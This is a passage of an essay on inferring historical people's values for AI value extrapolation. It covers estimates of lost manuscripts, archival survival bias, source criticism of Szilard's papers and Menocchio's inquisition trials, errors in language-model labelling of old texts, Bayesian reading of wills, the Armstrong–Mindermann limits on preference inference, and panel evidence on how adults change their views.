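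Kestemont and colleagues took their method from ecology. A surveyor counting species in a forest will miss some, and the number seen only once or twice gives a clue to how many. If most of the species turned up only once, the surveyor was lucky to see them and probably missed many others. The researchers treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting of it.

The formula, known as the Chao1 estimator, is

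f₀ ≈ ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where n is the number of surviving manuscripts, f₁ is the number of works that survive in exactly one manuscript, f₂ is the number that survive in exactly two, and f₀ is the estimated number of lost works.

In the simple case where every rare work has the same chance of survival and leaves λ manuscripts on average, the numbers of works with zero, one and two surviving manuscripts should be roughly in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second term and dividing by twice the third gives the first, which is where the squares come from.

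For English, the researchers found 69 works in 176 manuscripts. Of these works, 42 survive in one manuscript and 8 in two, so

f₀ ≈ (175 / 176) × 42² / (2 × 8) ≈ 110

Adding the 69 known works gives about 179 original works, of which 39% survive. Irish has 188 known works in 449 manuscripts, with 69 of the works in one manuscript and 54 in two. The formula gives only about 44 lost works, so 81% survive.

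To estimate lost manuscripts, the researchers asked how many more they would need to see before no work had only one. If x is that number as a multiple of the manuscripts already known, it satisfies

2f₁(1 + x) = exp(2f₂x / f₁)

For English, x is about 19.6, which implies roughly 3,440 lost manuscripts in addition to the 176 known ones. Fewer than 5% of English manuscripts therefore survive, compared with 19% of Irish ones. Across all six languages, 68% of works survive (799 of about 1,170), but only 9% of manuscripts do (3,648 of about 40,600).

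If anything, these survival rates are probably too high, because Chao1 gives a minimum for the number of lost works when works differ in their chances of survival. Still, the result for manuscripts is close to an older estimate of about 7%, which book historians reached by checking which books in medieval library catalogues still exist. The method also cannot count tales that people only ever told aloud, since these had no chance of turning up in a manuscript. If somebody used it to estimate the number of lost letter writers, it would likewise miss people who never wrote.

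In the University of Oxford's *Everyone has heard of King Arthur*, Daniel Sawyer, one of the researchers, suggests that the low prestige of English may partly explain why its heroic stories survived at such a low rate. After 1066, England's rulers used French, and if stories written in England in Norman French are added to the English ones, the survival rate looks more like those of the other languages. Sawyer doubts that Henry VIII's closure of the monasteries explains the losses, since English heroic stories rarely appear in monastic catalogues.

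Survival also depends on how copies were distributed across works. Irish and Icelandic manuscripts were spread fairly evenly, while many French literary works had few copies. Suppose each manuscript has a 9% chance of surviving, whatever it contains. A work with twenty copies then has about an 85% chance that at least one survives, compared with 9% for a work with a single copy. Even random losses can therefore remove the less popular works, and the same would apply to unpopular opinions.

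The survival rate for manuscripts is a better guide than the rate for works when reconstructing a person, since most private letters exist in one copy. Even that rate, 9%, may be too high for ordinary correspondence. A labourer's letter had no resale value, and few people outside the family had a reason to keep it.

### Where people drop out of the record

Counting lost works does not show whose they were or what they contained. In *Silencing the Past*, Trouillot (1995) argues that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, assemble archives, retrieve facts for a narrative, and decide in retrospect what was significant. The moments overlap in practice, but he separates them because different silences need different remedies.

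Women were often less likely than men to leave any writing. In the diocese of Norwich in the late sixteenth century, 61% of men could not write their names, according to Our World in Data, and the share was much higher among women. A historian who read every signed document from the diocese would learn far more about what men wanted than about what women wanted. Modern surveys can have a milder version of this problem, because many let one person report the literacy of a whole household, and that person is less often a woman.

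Records that other people made can fill part of the gap, but they tend to describe what someone did and not why. In Trouillot's example, a report that workers stayed away does not establish that they were on strike, because they might have agreed to stay home if it snowed heavily. To call it a strike, a historian needs to know what the workers thought they were doing. An employer's attendance book would not contain this information, which matters most for working out the workers' starting values.

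Wealth affects what people keep. Kestemont and colleagues cite estimates that about 20% of expensive manuscripts from the Holy Roman Empire survive, compared with about 7% of general-purpose ones. The real gap may be wider, because the catalogues behind these estimates come from protected collections and often omit cheaper books. An archive built from the surviving manuscripts would make the tastes of people who could afford fine books look more common than they were.

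**Retrieving facts.** Trouillot tells the story of a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people overthrew French rule. Later writers forgot him. The sources were poor, but Trouillot could tell the colonel's story by rearranging the evidence they already contained. This is the silence that a capable AI would be best placed to correct, since it could read every surviving page, including those that no historian has thought worth the time.

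Western historians largely ignored the Haitian Revolution. Trouillot argues that this began with the people who recorded it, who treated it as insignificant because they found a successful revolution by enslaved people unthinkable even as it happened. He compares opinions from the time with later histories to show how those opinions shaped them, without offering new facts about the revolution. An AI that judged how much a dead person mattered by how often other people wrote about them would repeat the mistake, and a language model trained on the same texts might too.

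Reading more carefully therefore helps most at the third moment, and at the fourth if the reader knows what to distrust. Lost material sometimes turns up and fills gaps in archives. Bookbinders cut up old manuscripts to strengthen spines, and somebody used a piece of one to stiffen a bishop's mitre. But if a woman in Norwich never learned to write and no clerk recorded what she said, there is no document to find.

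### Random loss and loss related to values

Losing records at random makes estimates less precise but does not push them in a particular direction. Suppose 20,000 tenants on a group of estates each wrote down whether they wanted the common land fenced off and divided among private owners, and half said yes. A fire then destroys 99% of the papers, regardless of what they say. About 200 remain, roughly half on each side, and a historian who counts them will usually get within seven percentage points of the true level of support. Had 2,000 survived in the same way, the margin would be about two points.

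Now suppose that the tenants who wanted enclosure were mostly richer, with dry houses and family chests, so that 1.5% of their papers survive but only 0.5% of the other tenants' papers do. The historian again has about 200 papers, but 150 favour enclosure and 50 oppose it, so support appears to be 75%. If ten times as many papers turn up, with the same difference in survival, about 1,500 will favour enclosure and 500 will oppose it. The estimate will still be 75%, and the historian will be more confident in it.

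The general rule is short. If r₁ is the chance that a record survives from someone who held a view, r₀ is the chance for someone who did not, and p is the true share who held it, then the share among the surviving records is

pr₁ / (pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀)

This equals p only when r₁ and r₀ are the same or everybody agreed. The number of documents does not appear in the formula.

If wealth alone explains the difference between tenants whose papers survive and those whose papers don't, a historian who knows which tenants were rich can adjust for it statistically, provided that some papers from the poor survive. Adjusting is harder when people's views determined whether their papers survived, as when a family burns a daughter's letters because of what she wrote about her marriage. Surviving letters from other daughters of the same age, class and parish are a poor guide to hers, since they were kept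 partly because those daughters wrote something different.

The opinions of Menocchio, a miller in Friuli, are on record because they offended the Inquisition. A miller who agreed with him but kept quiet would probably have left no statement of his views, and neither would one who was content with the Church. Anyone using heresy trials to estimate what Friulian millers believed would therefore greatly overestimate heresy, and reading another hundred trials would not help. Parish records of who took communion would lead to an underestimate, since people had good reasons to conform in public. Using both sources is better than using more of either, because their errors differ, but a miller who attended Mass and doubted in private would still look like a believer in the parish records and be missing from the trials.

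This also weakens CEV's safeguard against acting on uncertain volitions, which works well only if missing evidence makes the AI less sure. The historian with 2,000 papers estimates 75%, with a margin of about two points, and nothing in those papers shows that the true figure is 50%. To stay suitably uncertain, an AI in the same position would need other evidence of how the papers came to survive.

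## Inferring one person's values from writings, belongings and conduct

An investigator has to infer a person's starting values from what the person wrote, said, kept or did. Someone may write the same letter out of conviction or fear, so the investigator needs to know the circumstances as well as the words.

### Questions to ask of a document

Historians call this kind of checking source criticism. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel, 2026) describes the usual steps. The historian places the document in its time and setting, asks who the author was and what they wanted from it, works out how the text was put together and where it has gaps, and compares it with other sources.

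When inferring someone's values from a text, the most useful questions are whom the writer expected to read it, what they could safely say, what the genre required, and whether their private and public statements agree. Eighteenth-century letter writers often signed themselves "your most obedient servant" out of convention, so the phrase doesn't show that they were obedient. A letter criticising a patron who paid the writer's rent is much better evidence of conviction, because the writer risked losing that money by sending it.

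Carlo Ginzburg, the historian whose book *The Cheese and the Worms* made Menocchio famous, looked especially for what people revealed unintentionally. In the interview *Carlo Ginzburg in Conversation with Filippo Barbera and Maurizio Catino* (2026), he explains that such details give the historian some certainty because the author did not control them. He also warns against empathy, which he thinks projects the investigator's own outlook onto other people.

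Familiar words in old records can mislead because their meanings change. Ginzburg's *Our Words, and Theirs* (2013) discusses the historian Marc Bloch's complaint that people do not change their vocabulary every time they change their customs, with "liberty" as one example. In a medieval charter, a liberty was usually a privilege that a ruler granted to a town or religious order, so a townsman who praised his liberties might have been defending the right to keep outsiders from trading.

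### Szilard's papers

Szilard left an exceptionally good record. His archive fills 46.9 feet of shelving, according to UC San Diego's catalogue, *Leo Szilard Papers* (2005). Most of what the university catalogued in 1988 dates from the late 1930s to the early 1960s, after he moved to the United States at about forty, so his earlier life is harder to reconstruct.

Although the petition of July 1945 looks like Szilard's plainest statement of values, it shows at least as clearly what he thought would move President Truman, because he needed arguments that would persuade a president at war. In the transcription in WW2DB's *Szilárd Petition* (1945), the signers address Truman as Commander-in-Chief, remind him that the "fateful decision" is his, and explain that until recently they had feared an atomic attack on the United States.

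A petition also has to suit everyone who signs it. By the Nuclear Museum's count, sixty-eight scientists signed the final version of Szilard's petition, which opposed using the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms made public in detail. An earlier version, dated 3 July, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, without that condition. Szilard may have included the condition only because more colleagues would sign with it, so the final text alone doesn't show that he would have accepted the bomb's use once Japan had refused.

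In June Szilard had also signed the Franck Report, in which seven scientists recommended demonstrating the bomb instead of first using it on a Japanese city. Eugene Rabinowitch, another of the seven, wrote most of it. These texts differ in their conditions and arguments, but in all of them Szilard opposed a surprise attack on a city. An investigator can attribute that view to him more confidently than the rest.

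His private letters to Gertrud Weiss, the doctor he later married, provide a check, because he had no official to persuade when he wrote them. UC San Diego's summary of the collection, *Szilard (Leo) Papers*, mentions letters to her in German from 1936 to 1960. For much of that time the two lived apart and, according to SNAC's *Szilard, Leo*, conducted their relationship almost entirely by letter. But the bomb was secret until August 1945, so even if it troubled him, he might not have mentioned it in his wartime letters.

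Sometimes one complaint fits two values. Encyclopedia.com's *Szilard, Leo* describes how Szilard often objected to the wartime rules that kept scientists from knowing about each other's work, partly because they delayed the bomb. He may have cared about speed, or he may have cared about open science and chosen the argument most likely to persuade military officials. After the war he no longer had reason to hurry, so objections to secrecy from that period are better evidence that he valued openness itself.

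Szilard could write more freely in fiction. In his story "My Trial as a War Criminal" (1949), the Soviet Union has won a third world war and tries the narrator for his part in building the bomb. The story suggests that Szilard was thinking about his own responsibility, though he could have written it without feeling guilty. In "The Voice of the Dolphins" (1961), political advice attributed to highly intelligent dolphins leads to disarmament. The story is a satire, and Szilard leaves open whether the scientists who claim to interpret the dolphins made up the advice themselves, so it is not good evidence that he favored handing politics to a superior intelligence.

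Other people also shaped the record. Szilard's widow organised and published his writings after his death, including *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts*, a volume of recollections and letters that San Diego Jewish World's *UC San Diego Program to Explore Legacy of Famed Physicist Leo Szilard* dates to 1978. As its title suggests, the volume presents his side of events. An investigator could look for less favourable accounts in the 180 cassettes of interviews in UC San Diego's *Lanouette/Szilard Papers*, which the writer William Lanouette gathered for a biography. However, the friends and colleagues he interviewed were remembering events from decades earlier, and they knew how the arms race had turned out.

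### Menocchio's answers to the Inquisition

Szilard chose most of his own words, while Menocchio's were answers to questions at his trial, written down by someone else. In Scroll.in's *My questions were affected by fiction*, Ginzburg calls the relationship in such trials deeply asymmetrical, because the judges had the power to produce the evidence and could use torture to do it.

*Hearing Voices* (Zbíral and Shaw, 2022), a review of how historians use medieval inquisition records, separates the distortions that arise during questioning from those that arise in writing. Inquisitors often worked from prepared lists of leading questions. The people they questioned sometimes tried to protect relatives or settle scores, or agreed on a story beforehand. A notary then decided what to record. Bernard Gui, an inquisitor who wrote a manual for his colleagues, advised against writing down every question,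 partly because recording too many would make it hard for the witnesses' statements to agree. An answer that looks spontaneous in the record may therefore be a reply to an unrecorded leading question.

Standard phrases make it harder to infer a person's values from a record. In 1241 an inquisitor in southern France sentenced a woman named Laurence, who had confessed that she believed the Waldensians, a dissenting religious movement, were good men. That phrase appears very often in the same document, so it may be the court's category rather than her opinion. According to the record, she also asked the Waldensians for advice about her son's illness. This detail is less standard and suggests that concern for her son may explain more of her conduct than Waldensian doctrine does.

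Ginzburg's solution was to look for answers that the questioner could not have expected. He tells Barbera and Catino about Chiara Signorini, a peasant whom an inquisitor in Modena tried for witchcraft in the early sixteenth century. When the inquisitor asked why she had cast a spell on her former landlady, she replied that the Madonna had appeared, beautiful and ruddy-cheeked, and had told her to. After more questions and torture, she agreed that it had been the devil, but still denied going to a witches' sabbath. The story about the Madonna probably came from her, since the inquisitor was looking for something else.

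Zbíral and Shaw think that historians rely too much on such exceptional passages, and that unusual detail does not make an account true. Their main example is Giacomo Bech, a suspect in Turin in 1388, who denied everything until the inquisitor had him tortured. He then gave a long and vivid account of his life among heretics, including being sent to learn their doctrine from masters in Bosnia. Churchmen already believed that this kind of heresy came from the East, so the inquisitor had probably prompted him. According to the record, he confessed "of his own free will", a formula that in effect acknowledged the earlier torture.

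The two positions are compatible if we judge an answer by whether the questioner could have suggested it, rather than by how colourful it is. It also helps to ask whether the answer benefited the speaker. Menocchio's best-known statement passes both tests, because no inquisitor would have suggested it and it could only get him into trouble. *Menocchio, the peasant, on cheese and maggots* quotes him as saying that everything was once chaos, out of which a mass formed "just as cheese is made out of milk", and that the worms that appeared in it were the angels.

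Hearsay is weaker evidence. In 1599 a priest named Michele Carboni told the court that Menocchio had spent a night talking with a converted Jew named Simon and had praised "a most beautiful book", which Simon thought must be the Koran. Menocchio confirmed a few days later that he had once discussed his heresies with a Jew overnight, which supports the story of the conversation but not the identity of the book. Levine and Vahed, in *Ginzburg's Menocchio*, criticise Ginzburg for dismissing the possible connection with Islam too quickly. They show that he could have pursued it further, but the evidence that Menocchio owned a Koran is still Simon's guess, as reported by Carboni.

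Menocchio's renunciation of his opinions is weaker still as evidence of what he thought. Levine and Vahed describe his statements in court as frightened utterances and point out that nobody knows what he muttered as he submitted. In 1586 he petitioned for release on the grounds that he had reformed and that his wife and seven children were suffering, but any prisoner would have claimed to have reformed, whatever he believed.

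### Letting a machine do the reading

An AI could read all of Szilard's papers in an afternoon and label every sentence with the attitude it expresses. Recent evidence suggests that the labels would contain systematic errors.

Johansen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, a language model made by OpenAI, to mark emotions and irony in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books, which they had also labelled by hand. The model's accuracy averaged 94% across the six emotions, but this overstates its skill because each emotion is absent from most paragraphs. If five paragraphs in a hundred are ironic, a model that never reports irony is right 95% of the time. F1, a stricter measure that runs from 0 to 1, falls both when a model misses what is there and when it reports what is not. GPT-5.5 scored 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony.

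One of the misread paragraphs comes from a pamphlet by Matthew Hopkins, who hunted witches in eastern England in the 1640s. The model labelled it as sad and not angry. The pamphlet lists objections to Hopkins's methods, each followed by his answer, and the paragraph runs from the end of one answer into the next objection. The sympathy for poor people with natural warts is part of the objection, so it belongs to his critics. An AI that built Hopkins's starting values from such labels would attribute his critics' pity to him.

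The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model, which saw each paragraph alone, while the historians went back to the whole book for their close reading. A model with the full pamphlet and some background might well have identified the speaker. Johansen and colleagues also concede that their own labels may be wrong. But a second experiment suggests that the language itself causes difficulties. They had modern sentences rewritten in progressively older styles of English, meant to keep the same emotions, and a smaller program that classifies emotions did worse as the style became more archaic.

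Small errors can distort statistics if they affect one group more than another. Johansen and colleagues show this with the incomes of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers in 1920. They hid each person's recorded sex and had a simple program guess it from the first name. The program was right 81% of the time, but it classed about a third of the women as men, which lowered the average income of the supposed men. The true gap between women's and men's typical incomes was about 56%, but it came out as 51% when calculated from the program's labels. Other researchers have found that labels with over 90% accuracy can even reverse the direction of a result.

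There is a good remedy for averages. Experts label a random sample by hand, compare their labels with the machine's, and subtract the average error:

corrected average = machine's average on the rest − (machine's average on the sample − experts' average on the sample)

Suppose a model labels 31% of several thousand letters as hostile to the Church. In a random sample of 500 other letters, it labels 30% as hostile, while experts reading the same 500 label 21%. The model's figure for the sample is 9 points higher than the experts', so the corrected figure for the several thousand letters is 31 − 9, or 22%. A version of this method that used the true sex of about a tenth of the Stockholm taxpayers brought the estimated gap back to 56%.

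The correction is valuable for measuring opinion across a population, but it doesn't show which letters the model misread. A judgement about Szilard may depend on one letter, which someone has to read in context. The method also can't make a source more reliable. Menocchio feared for his life when he answered questions at his trials, so even if experts labelled every answer correctly, the answers might not show what he believed.

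### Inferring values from choices

People's actions are often better evidence of their values than their words, because acting usually requires giving up more. But we can infer values from an act only if we also consider what the person believed and what options they had.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in. If she wants money and is going by the odds, this makes sense. It makes just as much sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has decided from his manner that he must have the tens. The two aims are opposites in this hand, but nobody can tell which one she had without knowing what she believed about his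 cards.

The options a person had also affect what we can infer from their choice. Szilard eventually signed an agreement that gave the American government the rights to his inventions in nuclear fission. If he could have refused without consequences, the signature suggests that he cared little about the money or trusted the government with the patents. If refusing would have cost him his place on the project, it shows only that he valued the place more than the rights.

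A worked example makes it possible to say how much an act should change an investigator's mind. Suppose a woman left money to the poor of her parish, as people of her class usually did, and the investigator begins by thinking it equally likely that she cared about the poor or was only conforming. Those who cared gave at least the customary sum 90% of the time, and those who were conforming did so 70% of the time, since some forgot or could not afford it. Bayes' rule gives

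P(cared | gift) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

The gift has hardly changed the estimate. But if 30% of those who cared gave at least five times the custom, and only 5% of those who were conforming did, a gift of that size raises the probability that the giver cared to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or about 0.86.

| What the record shows | Probability if she cared | Probability if she conformed | Resulting probability that she cared |
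|---|---|---|---|
| Less than the custom | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| At least the custom, exact sum unknown | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| At least the custom but under five times it | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Five times the custom or more | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Departures from custom therefore reveal the most about a person. The table also shows how a detail can change the estimate. A parish list naming her among those who met the custom would raise it slightly, but if her will then turned up and showed an ordinary sum, the estimate would fall to just below where it began.

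Additional ordinary acts add less evidence than they might seem to, because they are not independent. Ten customary gifts would raise the probability to about 0.93 if they were independent, but a person who conforms once will probably conform the other nine times.

The calculation can mislead if it omits a plausible explanation. Many Christians believed that giving to the poor would help their souls after death, so the woman may have been frightened for herself. If fear was initially as likely as each of the other two motives, and frightened people were as likely as caring ones to give five times the customary amount, the probability that she cared is only 0.46. To distinguish care from fear, the investigator would need another detail, such as whether she required the poor to pray for her. If she was rich and had no heirs, a large gift would also be less surprising from someone who was merely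 conforming.

Most people facing execution would renounce their opinions whether or not they had changed their minds, so Menocchio's renunciation resembles the customary gift. He later went back to talking about religion, although the law allowed the authorities to burn a heretic who relapsed, and they burned him in 1599. His return to the subject resembles the large gift and is strong evidence that he had not changed his mind. His values are less clear. In the Los Angeles Times' *He Prefers Commoners to Kings*, Ginzburg describes a stubborn and isolated man who tried to convince even the inquisitors and wanted to address the Pope. A neighbour testified that he argued about the faith "just for the sake of arguing".

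### Graves, goods and wills

Most people who left anything behind left only objects. A grave is mainly evidence about whoever arranged the burial. If archaeologists found a farmer of about 3000 BCE buried with a sickle and a fine pot, they would learn that the mourners thought these things suitable and could spare them. Wear on the sickle or on his teeth would be better evidence of the man's own habits, because nobody arranged it for display. It could show what work he did and what he ate, but he probably had little choice about either, so archaeologists would learn almost nothing from it about what he wanted.

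Possessions that a person chose are more helpful, though owning something does not mean valuing it. Historians know several of the books that Menocchio read, among them *Mandeville's Travels*, a medieval collection of travellers' tales with a long passage on Islam. According to Levine and Vahed, Ginzburg's central argument is that the books alone do not explain Menocchio's ideas, because he read them through an oral culture that his inquisitors did not share. A list of his books would not have suggested his belief that the world formed out of chaos as cheese forms from milk.

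Wills come closest to a statement of values, since they record a choice among people and causes in which a gift to one left less for the others. But a clerk often supplied the pious opening, and law or custom might reserve part of an estate for the widow and children. A daughter who received nothing may have quarrelled with her father, or she may have had her share when she married. Wills are most informative where the law left a choice and the testator did something unusual with it. Most people left no will, because someone with little property had little reason to make one, and under English common law a married woman generally needed her husband's consent.

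### When conduct cannot separate wishes from mistakes

Menocchio may have cared more about speaking the truth than about staying alive. Or he may have wanted very much to live, but misjudged the danger or been unable to keep quiet. An AI would draw opposite conclusions from these accounts, since in the first he got what he most wanted and in the second he needed protection from his own mistakes.

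Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour can never settle such a question by itself. They describe a person with a reward function R, which records how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and weakness. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then

p(R) = π

An observer sees at most a person's behaviour (π) and has to infer both what the person wants (R) and the planner (p) that turns those wants into behaviour. Any R is compatible with the observed behaviour, because some planner produces π regardless of what the person wants. This is true even for an observer who can predict the person perfectly in every situation, which is far more than any archive could provide.

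The paper's surprising result is that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual solution to this kind of problem, does not work. Three absurd explanations of Menocchio are about as simple as any could be. He might have wanted nothing and behaved as he did anyway, wanted at each moment exactly what he then did, or wanted the opposite at each moment and always chosen what he wanted least. Each explanation needs little more than a description of his behaviour. A sensible account is longer, because it must also specify how strong each of his biases was and when it affected him. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible account from one in which both the wants and the planner are reversed, because reversing them adds almost nothing to the description.

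People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that humans share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. Nobody could learn these assumptions from behaviour alone, but someone who already has them can use a person's behaviour to infer what that person wants. Historians can therefore reject absurd explanations, such as that Menocchio wanted the reverse of everything he did.

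The reply works less well against the two sensible accounts, because people disagree more about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and they conclude that how we judge someone's rationality depends partly on our own culture and history. An investigator who calls Menocchio reckless may mostly be expressing a present-day view that religious opinions are not worth dying for.

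While a person is alive, we can supplement shared assumptions with checks that become impossible after death. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, we could find out whether Alice wanted money or Bob by watching her in other circumstances, for example when she knew what cards he had. We could also ask her. In principle, someone could even examine her brain to see whether she based her decision on the odds or on Bob's manner, provided that they knew how to interpret what they found.

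An investigator can still search the record for a situation where the rival explanations predict different behaviour. If Menocchio simply could not control his tongue, he would probably have kept preaching in prison. Levine and Vahed report that he spent another twenty months there after renouncing his opinions, and that his jailer described his behaviour as exemplary. This suggests that he could restrain himself when he had a reason to, and that he chose to speak later. But perhaps there was nobody in the prison worth convincing, or the jailer meant only that he gave no trouble.

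## Predicting how a dead person would change with knowledge and reflection

Suppose an investigator has established, as firmly as anyone could, that Menocchio preached because he thought his neighbours' souls were at stake. The investigator still doesn't know what Menocchio would want after learning some astronomy and thinking for another twenty years. In the notation W = F(s, c), the investigator knows s and has chosen c, but needs F, the way Menocchio would change under those conditions. He never lived under them, so nobody can check a prediction against the outcome. The evidence has to come from occasions when Menocchio changed his mind, from similar people who learned what he did not, or from general knowledge of how people change.

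This evidence is more useful for predicting some changes than others. A person might only have to lose a false belief, or they might have to apply their own principles to conduct that violates them, or form a view about something with no counterpart in their world.

### Removing a false belief

Late medieval Christians believed that most saved souls were first purified by suffering in purgatory, and that masses said for a soul shortened its stay there. A Norwich wool merchant in 1460 might have left money for a year of daily masses for his own soul and his parents' souls. If there is no purgatory, what would he have wanted done with the money had he known?

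The case looks like that of Fred and the two boxes, except that we know Fred wanted the diamond, whereas the merchant may have wanted the masses for several reasons.

| What he may have wanted | What he would want without purgatory | A clue in the will |
|---|---|---|
| To shorten his own suffering | Nothing from the masses, so the money is free for other uses | He asks for as many masses as possible in the first days after his death |
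| To help his parents | Some other way to benefit or honour them, if there is one | He pays for more masses for them than for himself |
| To have people remember him | A monument, or a yearly reading of his name | He asks the priest to name him aloud to the parish |
| To see God properly worshipped | The same masses | He also leaves candles, vestments or a chalice |
| To do what men of his standing did | Whatever such men do instead | The sum and the wording match his neighbours' wills |

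The merchant probably wanted several of these things at once. A person can also keep a wish after losing the belief that came with it. Fred hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody, and Yudkowsky supposes that this hope would keep growing stronger after Fred learned that celestial beings are a myth. The merchant's concern for his parents might survive in the same way.

It is also unclear how many other beliefs the merchant would give up. If he gave up purgatory and kept the rest of his faith, he would believe roughly what later Protestants did, and might spend the money on sermons. If he stopped believing in any afterlife, he would think he could do nothing more for his parents, and he might also doubt the authority of the Church that had taught him about purgatory. Under CEV he would learn everything the AI knows, so the investigator has to work out the effects on all his beliefs.

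The English Reformation comes close to an experiment on how people's wishes change when their beliefs do. In 1547 Parliament dissolved the chantries, the endowments that paid for masses for the dead, and condemned the doctrine behind them. But a man who left his money to the poor in 1550 might have stopped believing in purgatory, or he might have expected the Crown to seize anything he left for masses. The best evidence would be two wills by the same person, one from before the change and one from after, with private letters in which that person explained the difference.

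### Applying one's own principles

Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, but held more than 600 people in slavery over his lifetime. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he condemned slavery and wrote, "I tremble for my country when I reflect that God is just." In 1784 he proposed banning it from the western territories after 1800, but Congress rejected the ban by one state's vote. He freed two people during his life and five in his will, and his estate sold about 130 others, largely to pay his debts.

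Jefferson could have become more consistent either by freeing everyone he enslaved or by narrowing his principle of equal rights. He suspected that Black people were inferior in intellect, and a person who thinks that rights depend on intellect could use this to defend slavery. But an 1809 letter to the French bishop Henri Grégoire is strong evidence that Jefferson did not think rights depended on intellect. In it he wrote that talent was no measure of people's rights, since Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of anyone else.

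Historians disagree about why Jefferson didn't do more to end slavery, and each account implies a different prediction about how he would change. William Freehling describes the founders' opposition to slavery as conditional. Jefferson wanted slavery to end, but only if the freed people left the country, because he expected a race war otherwise. On that account, he needed to learn that this expectation was wrong. Paul Finkelman thinks Jefferson's opposition was shallow, and that he valued his comforts more and shared other planters' racial prejudices. If so, no argument might have changed him. Henry Wiencek argues that Jefferson's opposition faded in the 1790s, after he calculated how much profit the births of enslaved children brought him. If he is right, Jefferson mainly lacked self-knowledge, though other historians say Wiencek misread the calculation.

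Unusually, Jefferson's record includes some tests of what might have led him to free his slaves. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free Black astronomer, wrote to him and quoted the Declaration of Independence. Jefferson replied courteously and went on holding slaves for 35 years, so pointing out that slavery contradicted the Declaration was not enough. Later his friend Tadeusz Kościuszko, the Polish general, left money in a will for Jefferson to use in freeing slaves, but Jefferson declined to act as executor. His refusal suggests that debt was not the only obstacle, though he may have declined because he was in his mid-seventies and the estate was heading for a long legal dispute.

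A third source of evidence is a neighbour with similar principles. Edward Coles, a younger Virginian, asked Jefferson in 1814 to lead a campaign for emancipation. Jefferson answered that this was work for the young. Five years later Coles took the enslaved people he had inherited to Illinois and freed them. His example shows that someone with Jefferson's education and stated beliefs could act on them. It is weaker evidence that Jefferson would have done so, because he may have lacked whatever made Coles act.

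There is a little general evidence that inconsistency leads to change. In *Value incoherence precedes value change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2025) followed 7,126 children and adolescents from seven cultures and found that those whose values fitted together less well at the start changed more afterwards. But "fitting together" meant resembling the usual pattern of values, so some of these children may have been unconventional rather than inconsistent. Careless answers would also make a child look both inconsistent and changeable. The finding may not apply to Jefferson anyway, since he was an adult who lived with the same contradiction for half a century.

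### Responding to something new

In 1584 nobody had to decide whether a surgeon may take a beating heart from a patient whose brain has died and put it into someone else. To predict what Menocchio would think of this, an investigator could compare it to something in his world. A transplant is like giving alms, because one person gives up something that another needs. It is also like mutilating a corpse, and perhaps like killing, since a man of his time would have thought anyone with a beating heart was alive. Each comparison connects with motives he had, so the requirement that change should start from a person's existing motives doesn't determine which one to use. The prediction therefore depends largely on which comparison the investigator chooses.

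Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer version of Fred faces the same difficulty because he would need to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Some of his answers may depend on a more basic decision about what kind of person to become, so uncertainty about that decision could make hundreds or millions of others uncertain. Without knowing whether a well-informed Menocchio would still believe in God, nobody can say much about his views on transplants, marriage or punishment.

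Yudkowsky says the AI should keep the options open and wait when humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not yet made. This is a good answer for the living, but it does not help with Menocchio, who will never make the decision.

### How much adults change without help

General knowledge of how people change ought to narrow these predictions. One way to get it is to ask the same people the same questions over several years. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The same people had answered these questions three times over a four-year span between 2006 and 2014.

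They wanted to separate lasting changes of mind from passing moods and careless answers. If y₁ and y₂ are a person's first two answers, their model predicts the third as

y₃ ≈ α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. If people have settled views and their answers only vary temporarily around them, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people change their minds and the change lasts, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ rises towards 1.

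For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman pregnant after a rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would have given the new answer again by chance. Instead 147 did, so about 18 people, under 1% of the total, seem to have changed their minds for good. For 75 questions, about 40%, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change.

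Public opinion can still change a great deal, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question, which means Kiley and Vaisey could not test it. But if it resembled most of the questions they did test, many people who supported the law in 1972 still supported it when they died. This is a serious problem for the shortcut of extending historical trends instead of modelling individual minds, because it would attribute to the dead a change that came largely from younger people replacing them.

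The method cannot detect a shift that moves everyone equally in the same direction, because α absorbs it, and random errors in people's answers push φ towards 0.5. Four years is also a short time in which to observe change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used longer surveys, some lasting decades, and found small but lasting changes on most questions. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, give the average in Lersch's data as about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that rate, fifty more years of life would move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 64th percentile. In their own analysis of 609 questions from five countries, change during the survey typically accounted for about 9% of the lasting variation in people's answers, and differences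 that already existed accounted for the rest.

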